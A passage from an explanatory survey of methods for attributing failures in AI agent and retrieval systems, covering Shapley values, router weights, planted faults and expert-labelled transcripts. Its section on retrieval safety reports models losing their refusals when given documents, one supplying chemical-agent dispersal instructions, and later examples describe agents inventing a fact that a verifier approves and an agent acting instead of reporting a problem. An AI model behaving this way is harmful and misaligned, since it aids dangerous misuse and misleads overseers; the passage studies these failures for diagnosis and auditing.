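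Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, applied this to an AI agent with four modules, for planning, reasoning, action and reflection. They started with the small language model Llama 3 8B in every module, then measured how often the agent completed its tasks with each of the 16 possible combinations of modules switched to a stronger model. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Based Analysis and Optimization of Modular Agentic Workflows*, report results for nine models and more than 1,500 tasks. Running every task once in every combination would take about 200,000 runs. Ten modules would give 1,024 combinations, and twenty would give more than a million. Testers can reduce the number of runs by sampling some of the orders, but the scores then become less precise.

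Yang and colleagues say that the Shapley value captures interactions between modules. It does include them in its average, but the horse and the blender show that the average doesn't reveal the kind of interaction. With only four modules, a developer would learn more from the 16 success rates themselves. The scores also depend on the weak starting model, since a module gets little credit if that model already does the module's job well.

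### Reading the router's weights

Armstrong (2026), in *BOHM*, proposes a measure that needs no extra runs. It applies to systems in which a router chooses the component for each task. The router keeps a weight for each option, raising it after successes and lowering it after failures. In larger systems, one router passes tasks to another, and BOHM multiplies the weights along the path. If the first router gives a group of models a weight of 0.7 and the second gives one model in that group 0.6, the model's score is 0.42. The scores of all the models add up to 1.

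In one experiment, routers learned to distribute 880 programming problems among 18 language models. BOHM's scores, averaged over 20 repetitions, ranked the models in nearly the same order as their actual success rates, with a rank correlation of 0.93 (1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order). Single repetitions averaged only 0.74. Shapley values reached 0.98 but required 7.9 million evaluations, although these were only lookups in a table of stored results. Armstrong had grouped the models by their success on the same problems, which made the routers' task easier.

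BOHM did much worse in a second experiment, which tested five language models as routers on seven benchmarks. Each router chose among five tools that were also language models. The correlation between BOHM's ranking and the Shapley ranking ranged from −0.80 to 1.00 across the 35 pairs of router and benchmark. It averaged 0.22 when the tool with the highest router weight was the best one, and about 0.01 when it wasn't. Even in the better group, the router's weights were a poor guide to how much each tool contributed.

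The router GLM-5.1 sent 69% of a set of programming problems to DeepSeek-V3.2 and 18% to gpt-oss-120b. Across all the routers, DeepSeek solved 60% of the problems of this kind that it received, and gpt-oss solved 92%. Armstrong estimates that sending more of them to gpt-oss would have raised GLM's success rate by about 30 percentage points, though the gain could be smaller if the routers were sending gpt-oss the easier problems. BOHM gives DeepSeek a high score because GLM used it so often. But many of the failures would not have happened if GLM had chosen a different tool, and BOHM gives no score to the router.

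Routing weights therefore show which components a router tends to select, not which one caused a failure. Armstrong agrees and recommends comparing the weights with Shapley values, because a large difference can reveal that the router relies on the wrong tool. The weights would reveal nothing about the captioning system, since every photo passes through the same three components. The railway detector chooses between classifiers by a fixed rule, so it has no learned weights.

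Armstrong also makes the fair objection that measuring Shapley values in such systems requires removing tools from the router's menu, and a router with a shorter menu may behave differently from the one in use. An auditor investigating a particular failure can avoid this by bypassing the router and giving the failed task to each of the other tools. With five tools, that takes four more runs, or a few times as many if the tools' answers vary.

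## Planting faults in systems that retrieve documents before answering

When a real system fails, nobody knows for certain which component caused the failure, so it is hard to tell whether an attribution method has identified the right one. Fault injection avoids this problem because the tester plants a known fault at a chosen point, lets the system continue, and checks whether the method identifies that point.

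Researchers have planted faults in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems, which search for documents before answering, as the assistant for company rules does. A simple RAG system searches once. In the multi-step form, called agentic RAG, the model reads the results of each search before deciding whether to search again, and for what. A bad result at the first step can therefore send every later search in the wrong direction, but a later search can also find the right information and correct the error.

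*Doctor-RAG* (Jiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) treats two reasons a search can return useless documents as separate errors. If the query is good but the search program misses the right documents, rewording the query and fetching more documents may be enough. If the query is wrong because the model misunderstood something earlier, the model has to plan its searches again from that point.

### One wrong name in the second search

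Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026), in *When Failures Propagate*, built AgenticRAG-FP, a benchmark that plants a fault at one search step and tests whether diagnosis methods can name the step. One of its questions asks for the president of the new country that set up a Commission on Truth and Friendship together with Satyo Husodo's country of birth. The agent, which used Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, first answered it correctly in three searches:

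1. It searched for Husodo's country of birth and found Indonesia.
2. It searched for Indonesia's partner in the commission and found East Timor.
3. It searched for the president of East Timor and found Francisco Guterres, the answer that the dataset counts as correct.

The researchers went back to step 2, changed "East Timor" to "Chris Harrison" in the retrieved documents, and let the agent continue. None of its later searches mentioned Chris Harrison, and it finally answered that the president's name was not provided. An auditor who saw only this answer would have no reason to suspect step 2.

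Four methods then tried to find the fault.

| Method | How it works | Step it named |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Looks for the words of the correct answer in each step's documents, and names the first step with too few of them | 1 |
| Language-model judge | Reads the whole run and names the earliest step that went wrong | 3 |
| Frozen repair | Repeats one step's search on clean documents, keeps all the other steps as they were, and asks for a new answer | 2 |
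| Regenerated repair | Repeats one step's search on clean documents, discards the later steps, and lets the agent continue | 1 |

Both repair methods start at step 1 and stop at the first step whose repair produces the correct answer. Only frozen repair identified the right step here. The coverage method went wrong because there is no reason for documents about Husodo's birthplace to mention Guterres. It would probably have identified step 1 even if the researchers had not planted a fault.

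### Missing and misleading documents

In the first experiment, Pothuru and colleagues used three-step questions from the MuSiQue dataset that the same agent had already answered correctly. At one of the three steps, they removed the documents, replaced them with irrelevant ones, added a false claim, or added outdated information. They planted 584 such faults, and the agent still reached the correct answer in 484 runs. The table gives the share of the 100 failed runs in which each method identified the step with the planted fault.

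| Method | Fault at step 1 (43 failures) | Fault at step 2 (36) | Fault at step 3 (21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| Language-model judge | 26% | 25% | 43% |
| Frozen repair | 51% | 25% | 48% |
| Always naming step 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The coverage method scored 91%, but it did slightly worse than the rule in the last row, which ignores the run. The method named step 1 in 96 of the 100 failures. Its zeros at the later steps don't prove that the evidence had disappeared from the record, because the method would have missed it anyway.

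This is not a fair test of the work by Jiao and colleagues, from which Pothuru and colleagues adapted the coverage idea. Jiao and colleagues' own system uses a trained model to judge whether the documents contain enough evidence. That model agreed with a larger model's labels in 81.3% of cases, but Jiao and colleagues had trained it to imitate the larger model, and neither model's labels came from planted faults. The 81.3% therefore measures agreement more than accuracy.

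The judge's 43% at step 3 also overstates its ability to find faults there, because it tended to name step 3 wherever the fault was. It named step 3 in 33% of the failures that began at step 1 and 33% of those that began at step 2. Picking one of the three steps at random would be right about 33% of the time. Both the judge and frozen repair did worse than that at step 2, although with 36 failures the difference could be chance.

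### Altered facts

In the second experiment, Pothuru and colleagues changed one fact in documents that were otherwise relevant, as in the East Timor example. This fault is harder to notice than missing documents, which leave a visible gap. The researchers used two agents, one with Claude Haiku 4.5 and the other with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and added questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions usually need only two searches.

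| Method | Fault at step 1 (91 failures) | Fault at step 2 (51) | Fault at step 3 (35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Language-model judge | 43% | 49% | 57% |
| Frozen repair | 88% | 59% | Not tested |
| Regenerated repair | 92% | 14% | Not tested |

The judge did better here, and its choices of step 3 seem to reflect real evidence. With the Claude agent on MuSiQue, it named step 3 in 2 of 20 failures that began at step 1, 4 of 18 that began at step 2, and 18 of 25 that began at step 3.

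At step 2, frozen repair was right in 30 of the 51 failures and the judge in 25. Only frozen repair was right in 11 cases, and only the judge in 6. If the two methods were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time, so the experiment doesn't establish which is more accurate. The judge used about 4,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) for each correct verdict, compared with 5,750 for frozen repair and 29,400 for regenerated repair.

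### Why the two repairs give different answers

Frozen repair and regenerated repair both test a version of the but-for question: would the agent have succeeded if one step had given it a correct result? Frozen repair keeps everything the agent saw at the other steps the same, while regenerated repair lets the agent carry on from the corrected step.

Regenerated repair probably scores low at step 2 because of the order in which it tries the steps. It first repairs step 1, which was never broken. It then discards step 2, along with the planted fault, and the agent searches again in clean documents. In the example, the agent would have had another chance to find East Timor, as it had in the original run. If the answer is now correct, the method identifies step 1 as the faulty step and stops. This would also explain why it scores 92% for faults at step 1, where that answer is right.

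Repairing the last step first would probably help. Repairing step 3 would leave the false fact from step 2 in place, so the repair at step 2 would usually be the first to succeed. The benchmark's software can run the repairs in this order, but Pothuru and colleagues left that test for later.

Frozen repair has a different weakness. It keeps later searches even when the fault caused them. If a wrong country at step 2 makes the agent look up the wrong president at step 3, correcting the country alone won't supply the right president. The results fit this explanation. For faults at step 2, frozen repair was right in 19 of 23 failures on HotpotQA, where step 2 is usually the last, but in only 11 of 28 on MuSiQue, where another step follows. The judge also did better on HotpotQA (15 of 23, against 10 of 28), so the HotpotQA failures may have been easier to diagnose.

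Regenerated repair can help a developer find a point from which restarting would rescue the run, even if nothing went wrong there. Frozen repair is better at finding the step that supplied the bad information, as long as later searches did not depend on it too heavily.

### How far to trust these scores

All four methods had access to the correct answer. An auditor investigating a known mistake will often have it too, so this matters less for audits than for an assistant that has to notice its own errors while running. In the experiment with altered facts, each of the two repair methods could try only two steps, beginning with step 1. Neither could have named step 3, so those cells are marked "not tested" instead of 0%.

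The samples are small, and the columns cover different questions. In the first experiment, the failures at steps 1, 2 and 3 came from 22, 18 and 10 questions, with little overlap. A method's score can therefore differ between columns because the questions differ, even if the position of the fault has no effect.

The scores also exclude every run in which the agent recovered. Those runs contain no failure to explain, but excluding them leaves an unusual set of cases for testing the methods. When the researchers tried the first experiment on HotpotQA, the agent recovered from at least 96% of the faults, leaving too few failures to analyse.

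A more serious gap is the lack of a control. Because a language model's answers vary from run to run, some of the agents' failures might have happened without any planted fault. To find out how many, the researchers would have to restart runs at the same points without changing anything, which they have not yet done.

Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) included such a control in *MemDoctor*. They planted errors in an assistant that keeps written records of earlier conversations and pictures. For errors in the records, the control only reordered the sentences. Of 267 wrong answers that followed a planted error, 209 became correct when the researchers restored the fact, 3 stayed wrong, and the other 55 were chance results or also occurred in the control. If the same proportion held in AgenticRAG-FP, about a fifth of its failures would carry the wrong label, and a method could lose points for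 correctly ignoring a planted fault that didn't cause the failure.

In another test, Jiang and colleagues added two misleading records to those the assistant read, and it then failed on 8% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. Adding two unrelated records as a control also produced a failure rate of 8%. Without that control, a tester might have blamed the misleading records.

### Recovery from early errors

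When the researchers altered a fact at step 1 or 2, the agents in AgenticRAG-FP still answered correctly in about 70% of runs. When the alteration came at step 3, they did so in only 27%, perhaps because few searches remained that could correct the error. The agents still recovered in 82% of runs at step 3 when the fault was a missing document or an added false claim. Missing documents may have led to empty or irrelevant results that prompted the agents to search again, and added claims left the original documents in place.

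Only 60 of the 177 wrong answers in that experiment repeated the altered fact. The other 117 were wrong in some other way, like the answer about the missing president, so searching the answers for the false fact would have missed two thirds of the failures. The planted errors may have been unusually easy to reject, though, since one of them named Chris Harrison as a country.

Recovery was also easier than it would be in many real systems, because the researchers altered only the copy of the documents that the agent had just read, so a second search could find the original. If a company's rulebook itself contains a wrong number, every search will return it.

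The assistant that Jiang and colleagues studied is closer to that case, because a false record stays in its memory. When they changed a fact in the records, the assistant answered 45% of the affected questions wrongly, compared with 2% in the control. It cited a false record as evidence in 97% of those wrong answers. Changing the fact raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when no other record or picture supported the right answer, but by only 10 points when one did.

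These errors were also hard to diagnose. Jiang and colleagues had the same model check its own answers against its memory without telling it which answers were wrong, and it reported no error in two thirds of the cases with altered facts. When they told it that an answer was wrong, it mostly attributed the error to how it had used the record, because the record appeared to support the answer.

Retrieving the right document doesn't guarantee recovery either. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) tested one agent on 25 questions and another on 26. In half of the runs, the researchers started the conversation with a wrong answer that the same model had given earlier. When they placed a page containing the right answer first in the search results, the agents opened a page with the decisive passage in only 36% to 46% of runs.

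They then put the decisive passage directly into the agent's instructions. This raised accuracy, compared with an unhelpful passage, by 51.0 percentage points for the agent using Qwen3.5 and by 22.4 points for the one using Nemotron. In 19 of 51 runs, however, Nemotron kept searching until it reached its limit and never answered. AgenticRAG-FP treats each search step as one unit, but the repair may need to change the ranking of the results, the decision to open a page, the use of the passage, or the stopping rule.

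Outside such experiments, missing evidence seems to be the more common problem. In five of six agents, *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) attributes 51.6% to 64.1% of errors to missing evidence and the rest to poor use of evidence the agent had found. All six agents used the same retriever, and the paper concludes that their queries were at fault. Reading transcripts of real failures is another way to find the step responsible.

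### Harmful answers from safe documents

The cause of a harmful answer can be as hard to locate as the cause of a wrong one. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, tested whether a language model that refuses dangerous requests remains safe when it is given documents from a collection that contains almost nothing dangerous. They asked each of 11 models 5,592 harmful questions, first without documents and then with the five Wikipedia paragraphs that best matched the question. Another model, Llama Guard 2, judged which answers were unsafe.

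Eight of the 11 models behaved very differently when given documents, and unsafe answers generally became much more common. For Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. An and colleagues examined three possible causes: the model's own safety, the safety of the documents, and the model's skill at using them.

The model's own safety affected the results. Models that gave few unsafe answers without documents mostly remained among the safer ones with documents, and many questions that led to unsafe answers without documents still did with them.

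The researchers used two language models to judge the documents, and counted a paragraph as unsafe only if both judged it unsafe. By this measure, 5.3% of the sets of five paragraphs contained at least one unsafe paragraph. The table gives the share of unsafe answers for five of the models tested.

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
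| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-V0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |

Unsafe documents made unsafe answers about four times as likely for Llama-3-8B, but they were rare. Its overall rate is

0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% = 7.5% + 1.7% = 9.2%

so about 82% of its unsafe answers came with safe documents. Removing every unsafe document would reduce the rate only to about 7.9%, if the affected questions then behaved like the rest. They might not, because most of the unsafe documents were about malware, and questions about malware may be riskier in any case.

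Gemma-7B seems to be an exception, since safe documents made it slightly safer. To test how well the models used documents, An and colleagues gave them 445 harmless questions along with paragraphs that contained the answers. Gemma answered 42.5% correctly and refused to answer 22.2%, often because it wrongly concluded that the paragraphs contained nothing relevant. The other models answered at least 63% correctly and refused less than 5%. Gemma's apparent safety therefore came largely from its poor use of the documents, and a developer who fixed that might also make it less safe.

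### How a safe model and safe documents can combine badly

An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that came with safe documents and found two patterns. In some, the model used harmless information for a harmful purpose, such as turning a passage about police using GPS trackers into advice on escaping pursuit. In others, the model added dangerous information from its own training, although its instructions told it to use only the documents. The researchers suspect, but did not test, that safety training carries over poorly to summarising documents because it mostly uses questions without them.

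The comparison also changed the models' instructions. When the models had documents, they were told to answer from them, and that instruction might itself have made refusals less likely. One way to check would be to keep the instruction but supply documents on an unrelated subject.

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested five small open models on 346 harmful questions with no documents, with documents that contained the answer, with documents on the same topic but without the answer, and with random harmless documents. All five models gave the most unsafe answers when the documents contained the answer. They were safest with random documents, so adding text alone is not enough to make a model unsafe.

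The documents on the same topic are the closest match to An and colleagues' safe documents. With them, Qwen-2.5-7B gave clearly more unsafe answers than it did without documents, and Phi-4 gave slightly more. Gemma, Llama and Ministral gave about as many or fewer. Qwen refused to explain how to disperse a chemical agent when it had no documents, but when it had documents on the topic, it noted that they didn't contain the answer and then gave instructions anyway.

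These results support An and colleagues for only some models. The difference may be because Indira Saravanan and Fraser deliberately left out every document that contained the answer, while a document that An and colleagues classed as safe could still be useful to someone with bad intentions, as the one on GPS trackers was. The two studies also used different models, questions and judges. The judges are a weak point in both studies, since the three programs that Indira Saravanan and Fraser used to rate answers agreed with one another only moderately in most comparisons.

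Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, found a similar effect in agents that search Wikipedia or the web. In an agent based on a small Llama model, retrieving a single document noticeably lowered the refusal rate. When the researchers raised the share of relevant documents that the agent found from 16.8% to 49.7%, it still refused less often than the model without search. But the agent also had new instructions to search and summarise, and Yu and colleagues suggest that these may have weakened its safety training, so the scaffold could be responsible for part of the effect.

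For a model like Llama-3-8B, most unsafe answers come from the interaction between the model and the documents, so an auditor who tested the model without documents and then checked the documents separately would miss them. Finding them requires running the model with the documents its own retriever returns. The auditor can then swap those documents, keeping the question and instructions the same, to see how much they contribute. The auditor should also record why the model refuses, because if it refuses only when the documents lack the answer, a better retriever could turn that refusal into a dangerous reply.

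## Reading agent transcripts to find the step that caused a failure

When an agent fails on its own, rather than from a fault that a tester planted at a known step, somebody has to read the transcript and decide which step caused the failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could do this. Its benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 transcripts of failed runs, each labeled with the agent responsible and the step at which it made its mistake.

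The transcripts come from 127 multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents with different roles take turns working on a task. The tasks were questions that required searching the web, reading files or running code. A program called CaptainAgent assembled 126 of the systems, one for each question, and their transcripts have 5 to 10 steps. The other 58 transcripts come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system in which an orchestrator plans the work and instructs the other agents, such as one that browses the web. These transcripts have up to 130 steps.

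### The decisive error

Zhang and colleagues call a mistake a decisive error if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and suppose agent i made a mistake at step t. Correcting the mistake gives a new run, τ^(i,t), in which everything before step t stays the same. The mistake is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ^(i,t)) = 0

A step is a decisive error if the run would have succeeded but for that step. If a run contains several decisive errors, the label should name the earliest.

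Three experts on AI agents labeled the transcripts. Each took a third and marked the ones they were unsure about, 15% to 30% of them depending on the expert. The three then discussed the uncertain cases until they agreed, and checked one another's work. The work took 84 hours in all, about 27 minutes per transcript. When an agent had failed to find something on a website, for example, the experts had to visit the site to see whether the information was there.

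The experts' written instructions differ from the definition. The experts had to choose an agent, and then a step where that agent made a mistake. If several agents had made mistakes, they chose the agent with the most serious mistake. They had to choose an agent even if none had made an obvious mistake. The instructions allowed some subjectivity, and didn't tell the experts to consider whether a correction would have rescued the run. Suppose a search agent makes a small but decisive mistake at step 3, and a coding agent makes a glaring one at step 8. The definition selects step 3, but an expert who followed the instructions could well have chosen step 8.

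### Three ways to ask a language model

Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of asking OpenAI's GPT-4o to find the error:

- All at once: the model reads the whole transcript and names an agent and a step.
- Step by step: the model reads one more step at a time and says whether the newest one contains an error. The search stops at the first yes.
- Binary search: the model says which half of the transcript contains the error, then which half of that half, until one step is left.

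Reading everything at once was best at identifying the agent responsible for the failure, with an average accuracy of 53.5%. Going step by step was best at identifying the step, but was right only 14.2% of the time, compared with 11.6% for random guessing. These averages give equal weight to short and long transcripts, and to tests in which the model did and did not have the correct answer to the original question. On the longest transcripts, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found the right step close to 0% of the time.

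The wording of the prompts explains some of this. The step-by-step prompt asked whether the newest step contained an error that could hinder the work, not whether the error was decisive. A model that stopped at a minor early mistake would have answered that question correctly but been marked wrong. With the all-at-once prompt, the model had to count the steps itself. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) numbered the steps and added a short reminder of the experts' instructions, and GPT-4o's accuracy on the long transcripts rose from 6% to 24%.

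Less precise answers can still help a developer. When Zhang and colleagues accepted any answer within five steps of the labeled one, reading the whole transcript at once was right for 43% of the long transcripts. All three methods also correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often responsible for Magentic-One's failures, which may be enough for a developer deciding which agent to improve. However, this result covers only one system, and a model that tended to blame the web-browsing agent regardless of what the transcripts showed would have given the same answer.

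### Scores in October 2026

Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent commercial models on Who&When transcripts. Each row of the table compares the best result from these models with GPT-4o's best result in Zhang and colleagues' main comparison of the three methods.

| | Random guessing | GPT-4o, 2025 | Best model, October 2026 |
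|---|---|---|---|
| Short transcripts, right agent | 29.1% | 54.3% | 66.7% (Opus 5) |
| Short transcripts, right step | 19.1% | 25.5% | 52.4% (GPT-5.6 Terra) |
| Long transcripts, right agent | 12.0% | 55.2% | 82.1% (Opus 5) |
| Long transcripts, right step | 4.2% | 8.8% | 39.3% (Opus 4.8) |

The agent scores are higher for the long transcripts probably because those all come from one system with the same few agents.

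Zheng and colleagues do not state how many transcripts they used, but their percentages fit test sets of 63 short and 28 long transcripts. If so, 39.3% is 11 correct answers out of 28, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 24% to 58%. Opus 5 got 10 right. The test is too small to rank the new models, but their lead over GPT-4o's step-finding results in the table is too large to be chance. On the long transcripts, their lead over the 24% that GPT-4o reached with Ma and colleagues' improved prompt is less certain.

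A better procedure can make up for an older model. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o work out which steps used information from which earlier steps. Their program traces the wrong information back from the final answer, separately looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves, and picks up to four possible causes. GPT-4o then judges which of these steps, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. Tested on all 184 transcripts without access to the correct answers, the program found the labelled step in 50.0% of the short ones and 32.8% of the long ones. The program also has rules for dividing responsibility, for example between the agent that wrote a plan and the agent that carried it out. Part of its advantage may come from how well these rules match the experts' labelling habits.

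Zheng and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to find the failing step from the internal activations of small open models. When prompted directly, Qwen 7B identified the right step in 12.7% of the short transcripts, while a probe on the same model found it in 47.6%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models contain information about the failure that is missing from their answers. The same doubt applies to this finding, because the probe was trained on labelled transcripts and the prompted model was given none.

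In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a program whose only input is words and word fragments. It found the labelled step in 37.5% of the short transcripts, so a good part of the probe's accuracy could come from learning what a labelled step usually looks like.

### Corrections that nobody ran

The experts who labelled Who&When only imagined the corrections. The definition also assumes that every later action is corrected, which makes it much too broad if taken literally. Suppose an agent misspells a name at step 2 but finds the right page anyway, and another agent makes an arithmetic mistake at step 9. Correcting the spelling and every later action would make the run succeed, so the misspelling counts as the earliest decisive error, although it did no harm. The experts would have ignored it, but then the label depends on their judgement rather than on the definition.

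The alternative is to correct one step and let the real system continue. A single success is weak evidence that the step caused the failure, because the system might also have succeeded on a rerun without the correction.

Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, measured how much of a repair's apparent success can be luck. They collected 536 failed runs from three multi-agent systems. The same failure came back 68% of the time when they reran the task, and 81% of the time when they replayed the recorded steps up to a chosen point and let the system continue from there. So in about a fifth of the replays, the original failure disappeared although nobody had corrected anything, sometimes perhaps because a different failure replaced it.

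They also tried to repair the failed runs. Restarting the whole task up to three times, with or without advice about what had gone wrong, rescued at most 6.9% of them. Making one correction at a suspicious step rescued 20.1%, so targeted corrections help more than chance alone would, but most of the runs still failed.

Ma and colleagues had similar results with Magentic-One. They changed the orchestrator's plan or instructions at the suspected step, kept everything before it, and reran the system from there. This turned 18% of failed attempts into successes on one set of questions and 28% on another. Some failures could be fixed by any one of several corrections. A correction that doesn't work is harder to interpret, because the agent may lack the ability to carry it out. For example, a web-browsing agent that can't search within a page will still miss the passage it needs, even with clearer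 instructions. *TrajAudit* (2026), which tested corrected steps for 30 labelled failures of coding agents, adds that such a test can't prove the step was the only cause.

Reading the transcripts again also raises doubts about the labels. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of them and considered the label uncertain in 14, for one or more of these reasons:

- In nine, the system had abandoned one plan and tried another, and each attempt could contain its own decisive mistake.
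- In five, the agents had failed to coordinate. In one run the orchestrator told the web-browsing agent to click on a control that did not exist, and the agent clicked on something unrelated instead of reporting the problem.
- In seven, Ma and colleagues found no clear error at the labelled step.

GPT-5 found the labelled step in only 7% of the uncertain transcripts, compared with 53% of the other 15. Some of the models' apparent mistakes are therefore probably reasonable answers that don't match the label, although the uncertain transcripts may also be harder to read.

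*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) describes a Who&When label that missed the more serious problem. The label marked an early step where an agent still lacked information, but the system could still have succeeded after that. Later the agents got stuck in a loop, and the run ended when a content filter blocked one of the orchestrator's requests to its language model. A Who&When label has to name an agent, so it can't attribute a failure to the filter.

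### The invented fact and the verifier

Even with reliable reruns, a benchmark needs a rule for choosing between two causes. Suppose a team of agents must find the year a bridge opened. At step 4, the research agent finds no source and invents the date 1932. At step 6, a verifier told to check every fact against a source approves it. At step 8, a third agent gives 1932 as the answer.

If the researcher had reported that it had found nothing, or if the verifier had rejected the date, the team could have searched again and found the right one. Assuming it would have, fixing either mistake alone would have prevented the failure, as in the example of the caption with the blender. Both mistakes are therefore but-for causes, and each agent has a degree of responsibility of 1.

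Under the Who&When definition, the decisive error is the researcher's at step 4, because it came first. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same example but attributes the failure to the verifier. Its benchmark, TraceElephant, labels the earliest step at which failure became inevitable. The paper considers a run recoverable as long as a later agent has the job of catching the mistake, so failure became inevitable only when the verifier approved the date.

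Their formal definition doesn't quite select step 6 either. It requires that every feasible continuation of the run would fail. But a language model can produce almost any text, so the agent at step 8 could still have noticed that the date had no source and asked for another search. Taken literally, the definition would select step 8. Chen and colleagues choose step 6 because of the verifier's assigned duty. It is sensible to consider that duty, since people add verifiers because they expect other agents to make things up. But the verdict then depends on how someone divided the work as well as on what caused the failure.

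Neither rule tells a developer which agent to repair. Suppose that in 100 runs the researcher invents a fact in 20, and the verifier misses a quarter of those. If the other runs succeed, the failure rate is

0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05

Halving either the researcher's or the verifier's error rate would prevent the same number of failures. Yet one rule attributes all five failures to the researcher, while the other attributes them to the verifier. The developer should make whichever improvement is easier.

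The duty rule can also hide a bad component. Without the verifier, all 20 invented facts would cause failures, and Chen and colleagues' rule would attribute them to the researcher. With the verifier, the rule would attribute no failures to the researcher, even though the researcher would invent facts just as often. An auditor measuring the researcher's reliability should therefore count its invented facts directly. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) similarly records where an error entered a run separately from the step whose correction would have prevented the failure.

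### Full traces and outputs alone

A reader needs to know the verifier's instructions and input to decide whether it failed at its task. If the program that passes messages between the agents dropped the researcher's note that it had no source, that program may be what needs fixing. The Who&When transcripts contain what the agents wrote, but not the full input each one received. Chen and colleagues examined all 184 transcripts and concluded that in at least 21% of them, nobody could reliably attribute the failure from the outputs alone.

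TraceElephant contains full traces, which record each agent's input as well as its output, its tool calls and instructions, and the system's design. Of its 220 failures, 85 come from Captain-Agent, 91 from Magentic-One and 44 from SWE-Agent, a single agent that repairs software. To measure how much the extra information helps, Chen and colleagues removed parts of it and asked GPT-4o to find the failure each time. The model could look up individual steps and was given the correct answer or the software test results.

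| What the model could read | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| No information about the system's setup | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The failures, labels and model stayed the same, so the missing information must explain the drop. The inputs mattered more than the setup information, especially for finding the step that caused the failure. The experts who labeled the failures had the full traces, and some labels may depend on details that someone reading only the outputs could not know. A developer investigating a real failure has the same problem when the inputs are missing.

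Even with full traces, GPT-4o chose the wrong step 70% of the time. In Magentic-One runs, it found 8% of the failures that began in the first third of the run and 52% of those that began in the last third. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan often has no visible effect until much later. People also found it harder to identify the step than the agent. Before discussion, the experts' agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

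Natural failures are also much harder to attribute than planted ones, at least for Duan and colleagues' word-based program. It found the right step in 90.9% of failures with planted errors, but in only 27.1% of the natural failures in TraceElephant.

Rerunning the system improved accuracy less than the inputs did. It raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, which means about seven more of the 220 failures were traced to the correct step, and hardly changed agent accuracy. In these tests, the model proposed up to three suspect steps and described what each should have produced. The program then replayed the run to a suspect step, changed the agent's input to steer it away from the mistake, and monitored the next three steps.

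The reruns never continued to the end of the task, because Chen and colleagues had found that many runs would fail anyway due to the system's design. They could show that an agent behaved better for a few steps, but not that the task would have succeeded. A longer test with repeated runs might be more useful, but it would cost much more.

Saving the inputs is the easier improvement. Chen and colleagues did it without changing the agents, by placing a small program between the agents and the language model to copy every request and reply. Developers who keep logs only because the law requires them should check that the logs include these inputs, since rerunning the system doesn't always reproduce them.

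### When experts disagree

Who&When and TraceElephant both assign each failure to a single step. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) objects to this practice, arguing that a failure often has several reasonable attributions and that a benchmark with one right answer penalizes models for giving the others. In the paper's example, two analysts blame different steps because one thinks the agents should have searched the web first, while the other thinks it was fine to start by writing code.

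For the MP-Bench benchmark, three hired experts read 289 transcripts, which took 346 hours. Each expert worked alone, marked every step they considered a failure, and wrote down why and what the agent should have done instead. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, 56.1% were marked by only one, 27.8% by two and 16.2% by all three.

The paper reports that pairs of experts disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. These cases seem to be marked steps rather than failed runs, because the figures above imply an average disagreement of 56% across marked steps. The rate would be much lower if it included the many steps that nobody marked.

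Instead of one correct step, MP-Bench has a ranking, with the steps that most experts marked at the top. A model reads each transcript three times, and the steps it names most often go to the top of its own ranking. In the simplest version of the score, a step earns one point for each expert who marked it, and steps lower in the model's ranking count for less:

score = sum of [points / log₂(rank + 1)], divided by the same sum for the ideal ranking

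Suppose all three experts marked step 3, one also marked step 7, and one also marked step 9. A model ranks step 7 first and step 3 second, and leaves out step 9. Its sum is 1 + 3/1.58 = 2.89. The ideal sum is 3 + 1/1.58 + 1/2 = 4.13, so the model scores 0.70. If the label were step 3, the model would score zero on Who&When for naming step 7.

On this score, counting only the first five places, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on the long transcripts (0.58) and GPT-5.1 did best on the short ones (0.81). Random rankings scored 0.24 and 0.42, respectively. Combining one reading from each of three models generally worked better than combining three readings from the same model.

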